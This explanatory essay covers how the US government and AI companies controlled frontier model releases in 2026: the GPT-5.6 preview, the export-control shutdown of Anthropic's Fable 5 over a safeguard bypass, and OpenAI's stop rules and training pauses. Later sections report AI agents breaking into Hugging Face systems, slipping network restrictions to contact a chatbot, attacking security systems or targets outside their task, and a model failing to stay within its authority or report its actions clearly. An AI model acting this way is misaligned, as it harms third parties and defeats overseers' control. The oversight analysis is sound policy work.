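Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that the arrangement is licensing without published requirements. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the requirements, prepare to meet them and challenge a refusal that ignores them. OpenAI had no public standard to meet in June and depended on the judgement of two White House offices that had no formal power to approve its product. On this view, an unofficial licence can be worse for a developer than an official one, because it delays the release without giving the developer procedural protections.

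The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reaches a similar conclusion. It says the administration now influences the standards models must meet, who gets early access, and when the public can use them. It also argues that the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every later developer. On the right, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden.

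The Center for American Progress and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute both worry about favouritism. The Center describes hypothetical cases in which an administration gives one political party early access to a model before an election, or delays one company's model while approving a competitor's. Outsiders would struggle to detect such favouritism while the list of trusted partners is secret. The administration is also in an open dispute with Anthropic, one of the main developers. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. According to Tom's Hardware, Londoño warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with it.

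Ball expects the courts to settle much of this. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he writes that the most important legal questions in AI now concern the First Amendment. He wants to find cases that could establish that creating and using frontier models is protected expression. But a court has little to rule on when a company agrees to a request, because the company has no order to challenge. The company also may not want to sue the officials who will review its next model.

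The text of the order supports the other side, because it denies any authority to require a permit. OpenAI could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. The evidence that OpenAI felt coerced is mostly the timing. The Center for American Progress is probably right that the company had noticed how Anthropic was treated, but that does not show that OpenAI would otherwise have refused. One 13-day delay is also weak evidence of a regime.

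Supporters see the order as a sensible compromise. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the United States ahead in AI. Victoria Espinel, head of the industry group Business Software Alliance, welcomed its "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. She thought it would help infrastructure operators fix weaknesses before attackers found them. Flexibility is an advantage here because hacking ability has been improving faster than agencies usually write rules.

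Flexibility and security are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train its model to do well on tests it had seen, but they are much weaker reasons to hide the procedure. An attacker would gain little from knowing who makes the decision, how long it may take or whether the developer receives written reasons. Publishing those rules would address much of Ball's complaint without requiring a new statute.

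Whether the scheme is voluntary in practice depends on what happens to a company that refuses. The GPT-5.6 case doesn't show this, because OpenAI agreed. Law firms are already telling clients to take the scheme seriously. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access, and says the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

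OpenAI is among those who would rather make the scheme openly mandatory, despite its objections to the June preview. On the day Trump signed the order, it published a paper calling for compulsory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, along with independent audits and whistleblower protection. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI is acting from both sincere concern and self-interest, since compulsory testing would favour large companies. OpenAI's position is still consistent, because a company can accept a legal duty to undergo testing while objecting to a request with no published standard or deadline.

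The American AI Security Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would create such a duty. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations cannot replace the government because they lack the capacity and security clearances.

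The NSA would be a contentious choice. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the rival FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. An NSA review could be as secret as the present one. But unlike the order, the bill would attach a consequence to the review, because a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model.

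The bill would also limit how long the government could take. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the review was not finished in time. OpenAI had no such deadline while it waited for the White House to agree to the wider release of GPT-5.6.

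## The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 by export control

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued Anthropic an order barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's newest models. Within hours, Anthropic had switched both off for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order was the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the request of officials.

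### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and private testers helped to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak.

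Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter. By midnight nobody could use either model, though Anthropic's older models stayed available.

On 26 June, the government partly eased the controls. In a second letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The permission also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. The version with weaker safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if officials cared mostly about who the users were.

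Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost 19 days offline. S&P Global (2026) later called this a partial reversal. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the controls on both models had been lifted, but that it was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5. This may be why S&P Global called the reversal partial.

Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But four weeks earlier, the president had signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaimed any authority to require developers to seek approval under its testing scheme.

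### An export licence by letter

American export law restricts the sale abroad of goods and technology with both military and civilian uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS can require a single company to get a licence for a certain kind of export that didn't previously need one by sending it a private notice called an "is informed" letter. The requirement applies at once, and BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments.

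Commerce has used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that a letter often precedes a broader public rule. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in breadth because it applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States.

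Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis odd. Commerce relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet the letter restricted a Danish nurse as much as a Russian intelligence officer, and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve. Commerce also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision seems to fit a new AI model better, but it does not settle whether using the model counts as exporting it.

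Americans could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, but Anthropic shut them out too because it had no reliable way to check nationality at login. The rule covered roughly anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a student from India using Fable 5 in Boston would connect from a US address, just as an American classmate would. The order also took effect immediately, which left no time to build a system for checking passports.

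Reddie suggests that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It did make every customer feel the order's effects. But to keep the service running, Anthropic would have had to accept that some foreign users would get through, which was a legal risk in a national security case.

The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

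### Whether using a model is an export

Export law is best suited to controlling a model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send questions to its servers and get back answers, so a control on the weights alone would affect some of the company's staff and hardly any of its users.

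Commerce invoked the "deemed export" rule to reach foreign users inside the United States. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review doubts that answering a user's question counts as releasing the model. BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

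Commerce's best reply is probably that distillation could transfer some of a model's ability without transferring its weights. In distillation, someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software, where an engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs. The comparison is good but not decisive, since Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted abilities from its models through distillation.

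Rozenshtein also considers the theory that the models' answers are the export. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. A sufficiently detailed answer might qualify, and the user plainly receives it. This theory is closest to the government's actual worry, but it covers only dangerous answers, whereas Commerce had put the licence requirement on the models themselves. To justify cutting off foreigners who wanted help with harmless tasks, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to block dangerous answers.

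Two recent decisions weaken the government's position. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. House members would have had less reason to pass it if existing law clearly covered such use, although legislators sometimes act just to remove doubt. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule that put model weights on the control list.

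Anthropic's legal position would also have had a weakness. According to Harvard Law Review, the company might have used an exception for widely disseminated software. But it would then have had to argue both that it had distributed Fable 5 widely and that its users never received the technology. Lawyers may plead alternatives like these, but a judge might not find the combination persuasive.

No court ruled on the shutdown, but a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that the company builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and the order had cut off its software developers in Canada. Legion called the harm "existential" and asked the court to set the order aside. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, worried that officials could do the same to another company, such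 as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

Legion dropped its claims after the government lifted the controls, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Anthropic was not a party to the suit and publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. It was willing to litigate in general, since it was already suing the government over a separate Pentagon decision. With a product offline and officials willing to talk, it probably thought negotiation would be faster.

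### Two accounts of the same flaw

Rozenshtein summarises a detailed version of the government's case from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides demonstrated the bypass, and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks thought the flaw was serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work, and he presented the export control as a reluctant last resort. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official similarly blamed the company for being unwilling to address the government's concerns.

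Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the problem with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, but he insisted the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments belonged to CAISI, another part of the department.

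Anthropic argued that the flaw was narrow and that rival models shared it. After reviewing the Amazon report, it said that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company's 12 June statement did not mention. Every model Anthropic tested on that task, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

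Anthropic also said that a bypass might look worse than it was, because its classifiers, or filters, deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. The company made this safety margin unusually wide for Fable 5, so someone who gets past the filter may reach only material blocked as a precaution. Anthropic placed the Amazon finding in that category.

If that is right, taking Fable 5 offline did little to protect anyone from this flaw, because an attacker could have used GPT-5.5 instead. But officials may have been thinking about the other capabilities that the safeguards restricted. Fable 5 runs on the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A small gap in Fable's safeguards could have been an early sign of a larger one. There is no public evidence that it was, and Anthropic said on 30 June that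 nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the flaw look minor. It named the models it had compared but gave no transcripts or success rates. Kessler, for the government, did not describe any test, score or limit that Fable 5 had exceeded. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This seems to conflict with Kessler's testimony, in which he named CAISI when asked who assessed the risk. Both accounts could be true, because very good safeguards may not be good enough for a very dangerous model. CAISI's assessment, with its date, would help to show whether both are true.

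The disagreement is partly about what counts as a serious jailbreak. Anthropic conceded that the industry had no agreed way to rate one, which left governments without a standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale based on four factors: how much ability an attacker gains, how many different attacks the bypass helps with, how much work remains to turn the result into an attack, and how easily others could discover the method. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on at least the first factor, but an official worried about Mythos 5 might score it differently. Even an agreed score would only guide how quickly the companies respond, and Commerce could still act on its own view.

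### How well the order worked

The order was an extremely fast consequence of a test result. Anthropic took the models offline less than seven hours after the letter arrived, three days after launch. The order's wording restricted only foreigners, but it resulted in a shutdown for everyone.

It is harder to say whether the shutdown was proportionate. Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop almost every new model in the industry. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents an export lawyer's opposing case, that if a bypass might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. This argument has some merit, because the government could reverse a shutdown within weeks but could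 not undo a successful cyberattack.

The eventual repair was fairly modest, however. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 hands blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and users get more mistaken refusals during ordinary programming. A firm deadline for such a repair would have hurt customers much less than a shutdown. Sacks says the government had already asked for a repair, and Anthropic does not address that claim in either of its two public accounts. If the company did refuse, the order looks far more reasonable than if Commerce used its strongest measure first.

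The procedure is harder to defend. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company had no formal chance to respond before the order took effect. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in Ralls, a case about a foreign-investment order, gives companies a right to see and rebut unclassified evidence, but nobody tested whether a similar right applied here. Officials could have given Anthropic a written account in confidence, without publicly revealing how to break the safeguards.

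There was little review inside the government either. When a company applies for an export licence, the departments of State, Defense and Energy review the application. Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through that review, and that this one did not have to. Commerce could therefore take a model off the market with less agreement from other departments than it might have needed to restore access for a single customer.

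The Commerce Department published no criteria for lifting the controls. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious activity. In its own list of commitments, Anthropic also promised designated agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Little of this was needed to fix one flaw. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and might have offered some of it anyway, but it made these promises while its best product was offline.

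The shutdown's effect on voluntary testing is therefore ambiguous. It secured closer cooperation from Anthropic, but the company had already let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch, and this did not prevent the shutdown. Other developers could reasonably conclude that submitting a model for testing gives them no legal protection. They might still cooperate, but more to stay on good terms with officials than in response to the test.

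Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that officials should be able to block a model if third-party assessment found that it posed unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The company repeated the point on 12 June, asking for a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

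### The Pentagon's ban and the fear of selective use

Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. Being the only target was especially bad for Anthropic because it was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of his building. His department had not issued the order, but his reaction weakened the claim that the order was purely technical.

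The dispute with the Pentagon began over a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to any lawful use. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. In April three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

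Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. It won in California on 27 August. The statute in that case applies only if there is a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge held that openly enforcing contract terms in good faith did not qualify. The judge also found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

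Anthropic lost in Washington on 25 September, by two votes to one. The statute there also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts because it follows words like "sabotage". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

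The Washington ruling is the government's best answer to the charge of retaliation. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, since it had kept doing business with Anthropic during the company's years of public advocacy on AI safety. But the ruling concerned military purchasing and did not examine why Commerce acted in June. The ban also does not apply to the whole federal government. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major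 cases since 2018.

The majority in the Washington decision accepted that the Pentagon could act first and hear objections afterwards, because it had a legitimate need to move quickly. In a future shutdown, Commerce would surely make the same argument about a dangerous model. But a court might require more from the government when it takes a product away from everyone than when it only stops buying the product itself.

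The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for restricting its model too much, while Commerce shut the model down because Anthropic had restricted it too little. The decisions concerned different restrictions, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But it is hard for a developer to plan when the two departments judge safeguards separately and neither publishes a standard.

The evidence of selective treatment in June is suggestive but not strong. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as ahead of every other model at exploiting vulnerabilities, which is a reason to treat it differently. Officials also restricted OpenAI two weeks later, through a request. If Sacks is right that Anthropic received a request first, the main difference may be that OpenAI agreed. Commerce could have made it much easier to judge whether the treatment was selective by publishing its reasons and saying whether they applied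 to other models. Just Security called for roughly that while the models were still offline.

### Export control as a backstop

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate if it did not volunteer. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order. He came close to saying officially that companies could be penalized for not following a voluntary scheme. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but told a Republican member that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

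The threat is credible to a company in Anthropic's position. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in May, was preparing to go public, and that investors would worry about a government able to turn off its models at will. Anthropic also still relied heavily on federal contracts. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic to go public first and would have had similar reasons to avoid a letter.

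Export control power is poorly suited to stopping an unsafe model. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment of numbered goods. Fable 5 had a chokepoint in practice, because every user depended on Anthropic's servers. For an open-weight model, a letter sent after release would come too late, because people could already have downloaded the weights.

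Export control also restricts access only for foreigners. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A developer that checked nationality at sign-up could comply with the same letter and keep selling the model in the United States, where a bypass of its safeguards would work just as well.

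## Stop rules that companies set for themselves

A developer can cut off every user's access to a model. In their safety frameworks, many of the leading AI companies have described when they would do this. A company can act on its own rule without a court or a government department, but it also decides what the rule means and can change it.

### From a capability level to an action

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). It deals only with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

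OpenAI sets two levels for each kind of ability. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to sell the model.

Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

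That condition is weaker than it appears. The framework gives detailed examples of safeguards for the High level but not for the Critical level, so OpenAI would probably be writing the standard at about the time it needed to meet it. The framework separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI judges what is sufficient. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 version as clearer than its predecessor but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

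OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which can ask for deeper tests. The group considers all the evidence before deciding which level the model has reached. A second report describes the safeguards, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards.

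A high score therefore does not automatically stop a model. This flexibility is useful because a test can be faulty, or a model may have seen the answers during training. But it also makes it easier for a company under commercial pressure to explain away a bad result.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works on the same principle, with stronger safeguards required as models become more capable.

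### Who decides and who can change the rule

OpenAI's advisory group has no veto. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Company leaders also appoint the group's members and chair, and they can make decisions without involving the group.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from company leaders, and the board itself can reverse a decision or order a different course. Employees can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, which makes a bad finding harder to hide. But nobody outside the company has a vote. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses a test of accountability under which a competent body must be able to demand reasons and impose consequences. The committee and the full board together have roughly these powers,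 but both belong to the company that would lose by stopping.

Changes to the framework go through the same process, in which the advisory group makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides. OpenAI used this process in 2025 to remove persuasion from the framework. It argued that the risks did not meet its criteria for severe harm and that many of them needed a society-wide response. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, replied that no such response could deal with persuasion at the level OpenAI had previously called Critical.

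OpenAI can also relax its safeguards without rewriting the framework if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker protection. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are fairly demanding, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

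In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach, which OpenAI will continue to change and which may go beyond legal requirements. Where a law binds companies to their published frameworks, a promise may be easier to enforce in one document than in the other.

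### What the industry has promised

Companies made an earlier set of eight commitments to the White House in 2023. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple the following year. The topics included adversarial testing, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. The companies accepted a general duty to make sure their products were safe before release, but none of the commitments covered what to do with a model that failed a test.

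*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

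A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to explain how it guards its weights. The 17% may therefore reflect secrecy as much as poor security. Scores can also be too high, since a company can earn a point for a policy its staff ignore.

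Companies made further voluntary commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and twelve of them have published safety frameworks, though the summit did not prompt all twelve. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) presents the Preparedness Framework as part of the company's progress on its summit commitments, but OpenAI first published it in December 2023, before the Seoul summit.

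*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they organise their decisions. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of their shortfall without new research.

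The weakest areas included those that matter most for a stop rule. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. A company with such a framework could release a worrying model without clearly breaking its word.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from an earlier paper led by one of them, which drew on industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have managed serious risks for decades. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Like the White House study, theirs cannot show whether a company would follow its rule when doing so was expensive. Published documents also omit any model that a company quietly dropped after a bad test. OpenAI's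 decisions in 2026 are better evidence, although most of the details come from OpenAI.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. It also began monitoring Astra wherever the model acted as an agent, including in training and testing.

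This was less than the full halt the framework prescribed for a Critical model. OpenAI could argue that the halt did not yet apply, because it had only failed to rule out that Astra was Critical. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release. Officially, Astra was never a Critical model with inadequate safeguards, so the halt rule never took effect.

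A safety framework should encourage companies to prepare safeguards before they confirm a dangerous ability, and on a charitable reading OpenAI did roughly that. But OpenAI controlled when it made the finding. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before it had any Critical model, yet it still linked to the 2025 version when it classified Astra.

The evidence for the Critical rating was fairly strong. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a well-defended operating system.

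Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers, OpenAI built another version from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and used two previously unknown flaws.

The evidence for the safeguards was more mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate filters and monitoring to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse.

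OpenAI also tested whether the model would attack the surrounding security systems when given an extremely hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. In UK AISI's simulations, however, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its task.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. At launch, it let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced hacking work, and it planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else could use Astra for other work.

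According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards could mistakenly interrupt ordinary users during long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user might be able to review the flagged action, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface would stop. A company running a task on Astra overnight could find in the morning that it had stopped hours earlier.

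### Two pauses in training

OpenAI had already paused some of its research after a separate failure in July, when its agents, during a hacking test, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The pause covered research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. OpenAI reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

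OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a further two-week pause, which applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and some smaller experimental runs for longer. Other small runs and evaluations continued, and the pause did not apply to models already on sale.

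OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not give a dollar figure. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. This extra computing power is needed for as long as the monitoring continues, whereas a pause is temporary.

OpenAI's framework did not clearly require the August pause, which followed a security incident and only preliminary evidence about Astra. The company went further than its written rule by pausing work on more than one model, but it was arguably looser than the rule in letting some work on Astra continue after the 7 August warning. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework.

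OpenAI also set a rule for stopping individual runs. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The system relies partly on models' written reasoning, which does not always reveal what a model is trying to do. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was aware of this problem and said the company had designed its training to reduce it.

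An incident on 20 September soon tested the rule. An agent in a training run found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), a Chinese report based on OpenAI's own account, the alert came within 15 minutes and staff began reviewing it three minutes later, but they did not end the run until 2.5 hours had passed. Unless they had suspended the run earlier, they missed the company's own 30-minute limit.

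OpenAI considered this incident less serious than the earlier ones but responded more broadly, pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of a later OpenAI post. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, with training now cut off from the live internet.

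OpenAI's security problems continued after the pause. On 23 October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. OpenAI had started its own search for such weaknesses, so the discovery partly shows that it was searching seriously. It also shows that training had restarted before all of them had been found. UA.News reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

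OpenAI described its revised system in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. IT之家 reports that a central control can now stop further output from a research job within 35 seconds of a command, without relying on the job's own shutdown mechanism. This makes a decision to stop much easier to carry out, but it would not have helped during the roughly two hours in September when staff had apparently not yet given the command.

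### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, during the second pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had meant to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was less inclined than its predecessor to give up on hard tasks. However, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authority or telling users clearly what it had done.

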